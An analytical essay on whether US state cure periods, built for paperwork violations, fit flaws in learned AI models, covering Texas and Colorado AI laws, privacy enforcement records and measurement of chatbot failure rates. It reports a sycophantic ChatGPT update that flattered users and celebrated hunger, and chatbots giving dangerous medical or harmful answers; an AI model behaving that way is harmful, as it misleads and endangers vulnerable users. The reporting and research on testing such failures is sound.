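# Can a flaw in a learned model be cured the way a paperwork violation can?

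## Cure periods, learned models and the question they raise

A cure period is a fixed time after official notice in which a business can fix a violation of the law to avoid an enforcement action. Many US states included one in their consumer privacy laws, and legislators in Texas and Colorado have since done the same in laws on artificial intelligence (AI). So far regulators have mostly used cure periods for paperwork violations, meaning failures to publish, file, word or keep a document or notice as the law requires. An AI product can also have faults in its behavior, and it is not obvious that the same rule suits both problems.

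A typical paperwork case comes from New Jersey, where the state's privacy law lets consumers ask a company to delete their data, for example, and appeal if it refuses. In 2025 state officials wrote to ten data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, and eight of the letters alleged that the company lacked the conspicuous appeal process the law requires. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) obtained the letters through a public records request and compared some of the companies' privacy notices from before and after they were sent. One company had added an email address for appeals, and the state took no further action against it.

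In the other case, a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace it. Illingworth (2026) recounts in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* that the man ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. Illingworth later put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake.

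Those four answers are not enough to conclude that chatbots have stopped giving dangerous advice. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported a test in which a fifth of the answers from five consumer chatbots were "highly problematic". *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured the potential harm from AI recommendations on 100 real cases that physicians had sent to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 altered versions of them. Depending on the model, the recommendations had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because they left out something important. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was of some use.

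### From notice to no lawsuit

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, follows the usual sequence. The attorney general decides that a business has violated the law and notifies it in writing, naming the provisions at issue. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, the business then has 60 days to fix the violation and send the attorney general a written statement, backed by documents, that it has done so. If it does both, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise, the attorney general can sue for penalties.

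Cure provisions vary between laws. Privacy laws typically allow 30, 60 or 90 days, to give businesses time to understand new requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025). Colorado's new AI law allows 60 days if officials consider a cure possible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A business that doesn't fix a violation in time can end up paying. The ticket marketplace TicketNetwork settled with Connecticut for $85,000 in 2025 because, in the attorney general's view, it had failed to act on repeated notices going back to November 2023, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported.

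This doesn't mean the bromide advice broke a law. Texas, for instance, forbids AI systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, which is very different from a chatbot making a mistake about chemistry. But suppose a law did cover such advice, and a regulator sent the company a notice. The company's options would then depend on how the chatbot came to give the advice.

### How a learned model gets its behaviour

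Programmers write an ordinary program as a list of instructions. If a web form loses people's requests, somebody can find the faulty instruction and rewrite it. A chatbot is built around a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are set by training on data. Developers choose a structure and the data, and an algorithm then "grows" the model from them, as David Manheim puts it in *AI Is Not Software*. During training, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting which words come next, and nobody writes in a rule about a particular subject such as bromide.

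*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a language model answers a question. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks the next token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

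Suppose that at some point in an answer about salt, the model gives "bromide" a probability of 1%. About one in a hundred answers that reach that point will then use the word, and the rest of the answer will build on it. The tendency to give this dangerous advice is in the weights before anyone sees the advice. A flaw is a tendency to behave in an unwanted way on some range of inputs, and its failure rate is the share of relevant inputs on which the behavior occurs. No one could read everything a model might write. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of just 20 tokens has about 9.5 × 10^93 possible forms.

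Looking inside the model for the cause is not much easier. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) explains that an engineer can point to the line where a conventional program fails, whereas the cause of a neural network's misbehaviour is spread across its weights. Searching the training data is also hard. In *Why Your Boss Isn't Worried About AI* (2025), Boyd Kane calculated that a person would need over 85,000 years to read one popular dataset of about 11.25 trillion words. Kane adds that bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of large parts of the data, so developers tend to retrain the model and hope to outweigh the problem. Researchers have some methods for tracing behaviour inside a model, but Kane says they give only a partial understanding.

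### Why the answers vary

The random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, measured the effect by putting 30 questions about suicide to five widely used models, 100 times each. They counted an answer as direct if it gave specific information or guidance, which for some questions is the right response. One question, written from the point of view of a person who felt out of options, asked whether suicide could be justified. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 answered it directly 43 times out of 100 and refused or deflected the other 57, so a tester who asked only once could have seen either result.

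Switching off the random draw does not fully solve this. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to how busy the servers are. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen. In one test, the company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different answers, a figure that *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* repeats. The researchers also showed how to remove this source of variation. Their fix makes a given answer reproducible, which would help a regulator who wanted to replay a complaint, but it does not show what the model will write when someone else words the question differently.

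### The model and the system around it

People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which is the whole product, including the model's instructions, filters, settings and human operators. Some systems also have tools. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service agent can look up an account or issue a refund. The distinction between model and system matters because the same model can behave quite differently in different systems. It also matters legally because the Texas Legislature wrote its definitions around the "artificial intelligence system".

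Cantor and colleagues tested this difference by asking every question both in the consumer app and through direct access to the model, without the app's extra controls. On the questions that clinicians had rated riskiest, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time under direct access and 4.6% of the time in the apps. For one question about firearms, Anthropic's Claude gave a direct answer all 100 times under direct access and never in the app.

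But the pattern was not uniform. ChatGPT answered the same firearms question directly once under direct access and 25 times in the app. xAI's Grok gave a direct answer every time under direct access, and never in the app, when a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. A direct answer to that question would normally point the person towards help. So a company can change what users see without changing the weights, sometimes for the worse, and a product that behaves well may still contain a model that has the flaw.

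### When a cure period works well

The statutes do not explain why a cure period should suit one violation better than another. The reasoning below is a reconstruction, based on how the laws operate and on the violations that regulators have resolved under them. On this account, a cure period works well when:

1. the regulator can pinpoint the violation, so that the business knows from the notice what to fix;
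2. the business can correct it in the time allowed;
3. the regulator can check the correction by inspection;
4. the correction lasts;
5. the violation does little lasting harm, both before the notice and during the cure period.

In a cure period, the state gives up a penalty in exchange for compliance that comes sooner and more cheaply than it would through a lawsuit. If nobody can check the correction, the state has given up the penalty for only a written statement. If the correction fails a month later, the state has gained only a month of compliance. When harm is lasting, fixing the product does nothing for the people it has already hurt. A business that expects a first warning without a penalty also has less reason to look for problems before the warning comes. These problems are matters of degree, and one may be tolerable if the regulator can compensate for it, for example by continuing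 to check a fix that might not last.

The missing appeal address does well on all five. A regulator can pinpoint it by reading the company's website. Oregon's officials find many violations this way, judging by the Oregon Department of Justice's *OCPA Q1 Report* (2025). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Connecticut's first ten cure notices followed a review of privacy policies and included complaints about how companies explained appeals. A company can correct the omission by setting up a mailbox and adding a sentence to a web page. Anyone can then check the page, as Troutman Pepper Locke did without the companies' help.

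Inspection has a limit even here, since a listed address is useless if nobody reads the mail. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) reminds companies to check such mailboxes regularly. But a regulator can find out whether they do by sending an email.

The correction also lasts, since the address stays on the page until somebody takes it down. In Virginia and Utah a business has to state in writing that no further violations will occur, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data Privacy FAQ's* (2022), and a company can say that about an email address with some confidence. Consumers whose requests the company refused have had to wait to appeal. The delay could harm them if the company sold their data in the meantime, but in most cases they can appeal once the address is there and be little worse off.

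The argument against cure periods for learned models also needs the premise that flaws in their behaviour fall far enough short of some of these conditions to spoil the exchange. People disagree about this premise.

### Two first reactions

Software is quick to patch, so a cure period may seem to suit it better than almost anything else. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the instructions or add a filter for every user at once. Sixty days is a long time by that standard, and a lawsuit would probably take longer and leave the product unchanged in the meantime. Supporters can point to privacy laws, under which many companies took "prompt steps" after a notice, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *OCPA Six Month Enforcement Report* (2025). They can also cite the gap that Cantor and colleagues found between apps and direct access, which suggests that controls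 around a model can greatly reduce risky answers. And if the purpose of a cure period is to let businesses learn new rules, the case for one is stronger with AI laws, which are newer than privacy laws.

The opposite reaction is that nobody can certify a model's behaviour as fixed, so a cure period makes little sense for it. Kane writes that after retraining, a developer knows only that the bad behaviour no longer appears for the prompts the developer tried. Somebody else may find a prompt that brings it back. Wu and colleagues' results give this some support. Every model did worse when physicians changed details of a case without changing the correct advice, so a good answer to the wording in a complaint is weak evidence that the model will answer other wordings well. A company could hardly promise in good faith that no further violations would occur. Critics can add that the bromide patient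 spent three weeks in hospital before anyone could have sent a notice.

Fixes to ordinary software are not certain to last either. Kane concedes in footnotes that the contrast with learned models does not hold for complex systems and that programmers need tests to stop old bugs from returning. Demanding proof that a flaw can never recur would rule out a cure for almost any product. But a quick patch is little evidence that the flaw is fixed. A company might rewrite its chatbot's instructions in an afternoon and still be unable to tell a regulator, 60 days later, how often the dangerous advice comes up. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much evidence a business should have to provide before the attorney general drops the matter.

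## What the law counts as a cure, and what has been cured

Current law requires little evidence of a cure. The Texas rule requires a written statement and supporting documents, but nobody has to test the fix. Regulators elsewhere have closed dozens of cases, mostly about paperwork, after similar exchanges of letters.

### The parts of a cure

Texas legislators have written nearly the same cure rule at least three times since 2023. The version in the state's consumer privacy law, section 541.154 of FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, gives a business 30 days to fix the violation. The business must also send the attorney general a written statement that it has:

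1. cured the violation;
2. told the affected consumer, if it has the consumer's contact details;
3. supplied documents showing how it cured the violation;
4. changed its internal policies, if necessary, to ensure that no such violation happens again.

A 2023 Texas law on how payment companies label gun purchases (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 610.004*) has the same list, except for the message to the consumer. So does the state's AI law, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA; Texas Legislature), which allows 60 days to cure instead of 30.

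TRAIGA also softens the last item. The privacy law requires the new policies to "ensure" that there is no repeat, while TRAIGA requires them only to "reasonably prevent" one. This makes the statement easier to sign honestly for a learned model, because a company that can't guarantee that its chatbot will never recommend bromide again can still describe sensible precautions. It also means that the state may have to accept a cure from a company that expects a few more failures.

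The documents have to show the "manner" in which the business cured the violation. For a privacy notice, showing what changed is nearly the same as showing that the change worked, since anyone can read the new text. For a chatbot, showing what changed doesn't establish that the change worked. Suppose two companies receive notices about the same dangerous answer. One attaches the sentence it added to its chatbot's instructions. The other attaches a similar sentence, along with results from testing the chatbot on several thousand reworded questions before and after the change. Both have documented the manner of the cure, and TRAIGA gives no advantage to the company that tested its fix.

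TRAIGA also has no step at which the attorney general approves or rejects a cure. An attorney general who doubted a cure would have to sue and persuade a court that the company had not fixed the violation.

The attorney general can get better evidence by demanding information about the AI system after a consumer complains through the office's website. The demand can cover the system's known limitations, its safeguards and any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance. But the attorney general makes this demand before the cure letter, to find out whether a violation has occurred. A company that has never measured its failure rate also has no figure to provide.

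### What a failed cure costs

A company that violates TRAIGA and does not cure the violation in time is liable for:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, and the same for each breach of a cure statement;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

For a curable violation, the daily penalty is the main pressure to cure. Thirty days would cost between $60,000 and $1.2 million, compared with at most $12,000 for the violation itself. The attorney general can also ask the court to order the company to stop. If the company holds a state licence, the licensing agency can suspend it or add a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after the company is found to have violated the law and the attorney general recommends action. A timely cure also removes the risk of these licensing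 penalties.

By comparison, a company that says it has cured a violation when it hasn't faces a small extra penalty, at most $12,000 for breaching the statement, leaving aside other laws about lying to officials. It would still owe the penalties for the original violation if the attorney general found out. But if the company is unsure whether its repair worked, the extra penalty gives it little reason to withhold the letter.

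The law is less clear when a company tells the truth and the flaw comes back four months later. Virginia and Utah require a promise of no further violations, which a recurrence would break. The Texas statement describes what the company has already done, so a recurrence there might only count as a new violation. In that case the attorney general would have to send another notice and wait another 60 days, because TRAIGA has no exception for repeat offenders.

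The Texas Legislature also left open how to count violations. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to 1,000 people, the minimum penalty for curable violations would be $10,000 if the system counts as one violation, or $10 million if each answer counts separately. Most of the prohibitions cover developing or deploying a system with a forbidden aim, which suggests counting systems rather than answers, but no court appears to have decided this.

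### Which violations are curable

Under TRAIGA, the penalty for an uncurable violation is at least $68,000 higher than for a curable one. The legislature defined neither term, leaving the court to decide which violations are curable.

Some violations are easy to cure. Texas state agencies, for example, must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. An agency that forgot could add a sentence to the screen, and almost everyone would call the omission curable.

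A system built to encourage self-harm is harder to classify. If "curable" means the company can stop the violation, this one is curable, because the company can switch the system off. Almost every violation would be curable in that sense. If it means the company can undo the harm, the violation is uncurable once somebody has been hurt. A court might also ask whether the company can remove the flaw while keeping the product running. The answer would then depend on the state of the technology, and a flaw that was uncurable in 2026 might be curable a few years later.

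A court would decide whether a violation is curable only after the attorney general had sued, which can't happen until 60 days after the notice. A company deciding how much effort to put into a repair therefore doesn't know which range of penalties it faces. Even if everyone agrees that a violation can't be cured, the attorney general has to send the notice and wait 60 days before suing under TRAIGA, although other laws may offer a faster route.

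Oregon's rule avoided this delay by having privacy officials decide at the start whether a violation could be fixed. Until the end of 2025, if they believed a violation was "fixable", as the Oregon Department of Justice put it, they had to offer 30 days to fix it, but they could go straight to enforcement if they thought it was not.

### Violations that a company finds for itself

TRAIGA has a separate defence for companies that discover their own violations. The law firm Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) describes it as an affirmative defence, meaning one that the defendant has to raise and support. A company can use it if it learned of the violation in one of four ways:

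- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The defence gives companies a reason to look for flaws. Without it, a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might only be collecting evidence against itself. This incentive matters more for learned models than for privacy notices, because a regulator can read a notice but may never come across the prompts that bring out a model's flaw.

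Lawyers and legislators often think of such a rule as "discover and cure". Colorado's 2024 AI act did require a company to do both, and also to comply with a recognised risk framework. The Texas text only requires that the defendant "discovers" the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company whose testers found a dangerous flaw and whose managers then did nothing about it.

A court might well hold that the defence covers what happened before the discovery, and that carrying on afterwards is a new violation which the company knows about. The feedback route, read literally, could also let the attorney general's official notice trigger the defence, because the attorney general is a person who believes that a violation has occurred. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make the cure rule almost redundant, but companies can't be sure until somebody litigates the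 question.

### Colorado's version

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives officials more discretion. The attorney general has to send a notice and wait 60 days only if he or she considers a cure possible, and doesn't have to offer a cure period if he or she can show that the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. If a further violation is discovered during a lawsuit, the court may reduce the penalty because the company cured it within 60 days of written notice.

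These exceptions would help with a flaw that keeps returning. Colorado's attorney general could treat its return as a repeated violation and go to court, whereas a Texas company might be able to claim 60 days to cure it each time.

The Colorado act imposes few duties about how a model behaves. It covers systems that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, homes, education, loans, insurance, health care or public services. Developers have to document a system's intended uses and known limitations. Companies that use such a system have to tell people they are using it, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and let the person correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider. Both developers and these companies have to keep records for at least three years. Most violations of these duties would be paperwork violations, and a cure period may work well for those.

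An inaccurate prediction is not in itself a violation. The right to correct data doesn't extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so a job applicant could have a wrong employment date corrected but could not demand that the company correct the score. A person who believes the system discriminated has to rely on the state's existing discrimination laws, which the act's cure period doesn't cover. The act mostly excludes general-purpose chatbots as long as nobody markets or sets them up for such decisions and their usage policies forbid that use. It would not cover the advice about bromide.

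The requirement for human review comes closest to a duty about behaviour. The reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant evidence and not "default to the system output". A company could cure a missing review process by appointing a reviewer, but it would be harder to show that the reviewer exercises independent judgment. A regulator would probably need to compare the reviewer's decisions with the system's recommendations over time.

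The record-keeping rules could help regulators check other kinds of cure. Companies' records can include system version numbers and change logs, and developers must tell their customers about updates likely to affect a system's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use. An official could use these records and notices to establish what a company changed during the 60 days and when, but not whether the change worked.

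From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must also report each year on how many cure periods the office offered, how many companies missed them, and in how many cases a cure did not seem possible. The whole cure provision, including the reporting duty, expires on January 1, 2030, so legislators can count on only two of these reports before then. The attorney general need not report whether a cured violation came back, which is the most important thing to know about a learned model. The office may not have much capacity to find out. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave it $46,190 for the act, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

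According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act replaces the 2024 act. It has no equivalent of the old discover-and-cure defence. A Colorado company that finds its own violation can fix it quietly or hope that the attorney general will offer a cure period, but it gets no formal protection for having looked for the violation.

### Stopping a violation and undoing its harm

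A company can stop a violation without helping anyone it has already harmed. This matters a great deal after a data breach, though hardly at all when the violation is a missing email address. California has addressed the issue directly.

According to TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), California is the exception among states in letting consumers sue over data security failures under its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Consumers whose data leaked because of poor security can claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums that don't depend on proving a loss. They first have to give the business 30 days' notice. If a cure is possible, and the business actually cures the violation and states in writing that no more will occur, the consumers lose that claim. Putting reasonable security in place after a breach may prevent another, but it does nothing about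 the data already copied, and the Act does not count it as a cure of the original breach.

Most repairs to a learned model resemble better security added after a data breach. If OpenAI retrained ChatGPT never to suggest bromide again, that would protect the next person who asked about salt but would not help the man who spent three weeks in hospital. By California's reasoning, the company would have prevented further violations without curing the original one.

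The comparison is limited because California's rule decides whether a victim can claim money, while a state penalty has other purposes, such as getting companies to comply. A legislature could reasonably waive the penalty because a company had stopped the violation, and still let victims sue. TRAIGA doesn't let them sue, since only the attorney general can enforce it, although they may have claims under other laws. So if the attorney general accepts a cure, the people harmed get nothing under the act, and the company doesn't have to tell them it has fixed the problem.

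Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act of 1970, a consumer who wants damages for a deceptive sales practice must first write to the business and demand a remedy. The business can block that consumer's claim for damages if, within 30 days, it corrects, repairs or replaces what it sold, or agrees to do so within a reasonable time. To block a class action for damages, it must also make reasonable efforts to find other customers in the same position, offer them the same remedy if they ask for it, and stop the practice. But a consumer who only wants a court to order the business to stop can sue without sending the letter.

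Under the 1970 act, a business can't avoid paying damages merely by improving its product for future customers. The purchases legislators had in mind were easier to remedy, since a shop can replace a faulty washing machine or refund the price. A company can't undo someone's three weeks in hospital, although it could offer compensation. The act's requirement to look for other affected customers may be more useful for AI. A company that keeps its chatbot's conversations could search for people who received the same dangerous advice and warn them, which would prevent some harm that changing the model can't. Texas's cure rule for AI does not require such a search.

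### What companies have cured

The most detailed public evidence comes from the ten New Jersey letters that Troutman Pepper Locke obtained. They contain 37 allegations, and all but one are about notices, links or procedures for making requests.

Nine letters faulted a company's explanation of how consumers could exercise their rights, eight faulted its appeal process, and seven faulted its description of the data it shared with others. Another five said the company had not made clear how to opt out of the sale or processing of personal data. Two companies required people to open a new account to make a request.

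The exception was an allegation that a company had not taken reasonable measures to keep data secure. This is the closest of the 37 to a flaw in a learned model, because an outsider can't check a company's security by reading its website and "reasonable" is a matter of degree. The state closed that case too, but Troutman Pepper Locke does not describe what the company did to satisfy the state.

The firm looked at the privacy notices of three recipients, which had responded quite differently. The company that added an email address for appeals also reorganised its explanation of consumers' rights and revised the list of data it shares. Another made modest changes and still seemed to rely on a single "unsubscribe" page for most requests. The third most recently replaced its notice nearly a year after receiving its letter, possibly as part of a wider update for several states. The state took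 no further action against any of them. Even for paperwork violations, then, a closed case does not always mean that the company made a visible and complete correction within 30 days.

The closure of all ten cases is also less impressive than it sounds, because New Jersey released only letters that the recipients had resolved. Any company that ignored its letter or was still disputing it would not be in the set. The state had probably also chosen easy cases. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks that officials checked privacy notices for obvious omissions. All ten recipients had registered as data brokers in California, which publishes the list.

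Oregon relied more on public complaints, and its record is a little more varied. The Oregon Department of Justice received 214 complaints in the privacy law's first year. It set aside those unrelated to the law or involving exempt organisations, which left 91. From these it opened and closed 38 cases in which it had sent a cure letter. The department's *Attorney General Rayfield Releases 6 Month Report on Oregon Consumer Privacy Act* counted 21 closed cases and listed missing, inadequate and confusing disclosures among the common problems. By the end of the year most companies had updated their privacy notices, improved how they handled consumers' rights, or both, according to the department's *Attorney General Rayfield Releases One Year Report on Oregon Consumer Privacy Act*.

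Some of Oregon's complaints were about problems that an official would not notice just by looking at a company's website. Consumers can ask for a list of the specific companies that received their data, and 19 complaints described businesses that claimed to offer this but mishandled the requests. Other companies told people to download their data from their accounts, but the downloads left out information the companies kept internally, such as marketing profiles.

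One consumer mistyped a birthdate when opening an account, and the company's system took the person for a very young child. The automated help made it impossible to correct the date. Oregon's officials responded by telling companies to have some human involvement in handling privacy problems. This case did concern how an automated system behaved, but the fault was easy to reproduce, and a staff member could fix it by changing one entry. Nothing in the published records from New Jersey or Oregon describes a company curing a flaw in a learned model's behaviour.

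TicketNetwork's privacy notice was largely unreadable and left out important rights, and some of the tools for consumers to make requests did not work. According to Connecticut's attorney general, the company repeatedly said it had cured these violations when it had not. It paid to settle the case and agreed to keep figures on consumer requests and report them to the state.

The state could catch this because anyone could open the notice and try the tools. Reaching a settlement still took about 20 months from the first letter in November 2023. A false or mistaken statement about a chatbot would be much harder to catch.

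### No public notice under an AI law

No notice under TRAIGA appears to be on public record as of early December 2026, 11 months after the law took effect. That is weak evidence that the attorney general hasn't sent any. New Jersey's letters became public only because a law firm asked for them, and the Oregon Department of Justice treats open cases as confidential. If a Texas company received a notice and cured the violation, there would be no lawsuit. Colorado's act is not yet in force.

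On October 23, 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's behaviour, but apparently under a different law. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton's office alleges ChatGPT has encouraged vulnerable people into suicide and helped mass shooters. The claims are for breach of consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state's general consumer protection statute doesn't give a company 60 days to cure.

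Paxton is asking for much more than a cure letter would provide. The proposed court order would require OpenAI to block minors from using its product and to get approval from a court-appointed evaluator before releasing any new model. Under TRAIGA's cure rule, by contrast, the company itself states that it has cured the violation. Paxton's claims are still only allegations, and the order is only a request.

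Attorneys general in other states are also using older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to police AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). If this continues, the cure periods in AI laws may matter less than their wording suggests, because an attorney general who doesn't want to offer one can often use a different statute. The attorney general would then decide whether a company gets a chance to fix the problem first, and the company could not rely on getting one.

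### Where cure periods remain

Many states intended their cure periods to be temporary. Bloomberg Law counted five due to end between October 2025 and January 2026. The table combines the expiry dates in *Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), a chart by the software industry group BSA, with the terms of the other states' laws. New Jersey's expiry date has passed since BSA last revised the chart in May 2026.

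| Position in December 2026 | State laws |
|---|---|
| Mandatory cure period has lapsed | California (January 2023), Connecticut (December 2024), Colorado (January 2025), Montana (October 2025), Delaware and New Hampshire (December 2025), Oregon and Minnesota (January 2026), New Jersey (July 2026) |
| Officials may offer one | Maryland (until April 2027), Florida |
| Permanent | Iowa (90 days), Tennessee (60 days), Indiana, Kentucky, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Virginia (30 days each) |
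| No cure period | Rhode Island |
| Privacy law not yet in force | Oklahoma and Louisiana (January 2027), Alabama (May 2027), Vermont (January 2028) |
| AI laws | Texas (60 days, permanent), Colorado (60 days, January 2027 to January 2030) |

The 24 privacy laws are those listed in Mayer Brown's *State Privacy Law Tracker* as of June 2026. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* confirms that Iowa's 90-day cure period is permanent and that Maryland's attorney general can choose whether to offer a cure. According to CodaMail's *US State Privacy Laws*, Louisiana offers a 30-day cure period until July 2027, six months after its law takes effect, and Vermont offers a 60-day one until June 2029. But CodaMail's entry for Maryland conflicts with Perkins Coie's account, so the Louisiana and Vermont terms need checking against the statutes.

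Nine of the 20 privacy laws in force once had a mandatory cure period and no longer do, which fits the idea that the periods were meant to help businesses learn new rules. Colorado's legislators followed the same pattern for AI by limiting their cure rule to three years. Texas's legislators made theirs permanent, as they had for privacy, so a company will still be able to claim 60 days to cure a violation long after the law is no longer new.

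In Connecticut, the attorney general can still give a company time to fix a problem after the mandatory cure period ends. The statute lists considerations for this decision, including the number of violations, the size of the business, the likelihood of injury to the public, and whether the violation probably came from "human or technical error". The last is easy to apply to a broken web form. But a chatbot's dangerous answer may come from weights that nobody set by hand, in a system working as its developers built it, so an official would first have to decide whether the answer is an error at all.

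## What counts as a flaw, and when a flaw is a violation

A cure period works only if the business can tell from the notice what it must fix. That is easy when the violation is a missing email address. With a chatbot, the regulator may have only one saved example of a dangerous answer and not know how many other questions would produce something similar.

### Measuring a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers what makes behaviour unwanted, but not how often it occurs. That is the failure rate, which depends on the inputs as well as the model.

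Suppose a chatbot recommends bromide in one in 1,000 answers to ordinary questions about salt, but in one in ten answers if the user also mentions cleaning a hot tub, where bromide has a legitimate use. If 1% of users' questions mention hot tubs, the failure rate is about 0.2% (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1). If a tester mentions hot tubs in half the questions, the rate is about 5%. The company and the tester could correctly report these two different rates for the same model.

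Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found this kind of difference in real models. They estimated how often ten openly available models wrote extremely long or repetitive answers to computer-generated prompts. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, so the researchers treat the probability of failure as a property of the model and the prompts together. They warn against reading their figures as estimates of what ordinary users would see.

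### What one bad answer shows

One bad answer proves that a model can fail, but it is little evidence of how often it does. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that testing a prompt once can only give a failure rate of 0% or 100%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small language models. One request was for help writing an email to trick people into revealing their bank details. With random sampling switched off, so that each request got a single answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With sampling on and 10,000 answers collected per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Rewording a request,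 without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of 100 or more.

A commercial product with extra safeguards may do better than these models. But at a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means one harmful answer a day on average. If any harmful answer counts as a flaw, nearly every chatbot has flaws, and a law that punished companies just for having one would cover nearly the whole industry. A workable rule needs to set a failure rate above which a flaw counts as a violation.

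One answer can also mislead people about what the flaw is. In April 2025 a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. It replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update had made the model too eager to please, so that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A regulator who saw only the exchange about hunger might have concluded that the flaw was confined to advice about eating disorders.

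### Four kinds of flaw

How easily a regulator can pinpoint a flaw depends largely on where it comes from. The four kinds below are a missing disclosure, a wrong setting or instruction, a gap in a filter, and a learned tendency.

A missing disclosure is a paperwork violation, even when it concerns an AI product. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated whether three chatbot companies had told users enough about "hallucinations", the false or misleading information that chatbots sometimes produce. One of them, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had told users only that its answers were "for reference only", and had not translated this into Italian, according to the lawyers' network GALA. DeepSeek agreed to several measures, including a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, and had 90 days to carry them out. Anyone can check for the warning by opening the app.

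DeepSeek also promised to reduce its model's hallucinations, but said nobody knew how to eliminate them. The Authority accepted this and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek could therefore satisfy the regulator about the disclosure even though its model still hallucinated.

A wrong setting or instruction is a rule that a person wrote into the system. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, describes one. Until June 2023, Earnest's software rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, before anyone had assessed whether they could repay. A regulator may need the company's records to find such a rule, but can then identify it exactly, and the company can delete it, much as it could correct a paperwork violation.

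A gap in a filter is harder to pinpoint. If a company blocks answers containing the word "bromide", the filter will miss an answer that uses the chemical formula, NaBr, instead. The company could add the formula to the list, but neither it nor the regulator could be sure that no other gaps remained. The chatbot apps that Cantor and colleagues tested are an imperfect real example. Their safeguards let through some direct answers to the riskiest questions about suicide, but an outsider can't tell how much of this was due to filters and how much to the apps' instructions.

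A learned tendency comes from training, and OpenAI has explained in detail how one such tendency, ChatGPT's flattery, arose. During training, the company rates the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes this and several other changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, combined to make the model flatter people.

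OpenAI did not test for flattery before releasing the model. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had full access to the model and still couldn't say beforehand what was wrong. A state official with a few saved conversations would have found it even harder. Bias and invented facts are often learned tendencies too, and flaws of this kind are the least like paperwork violations.

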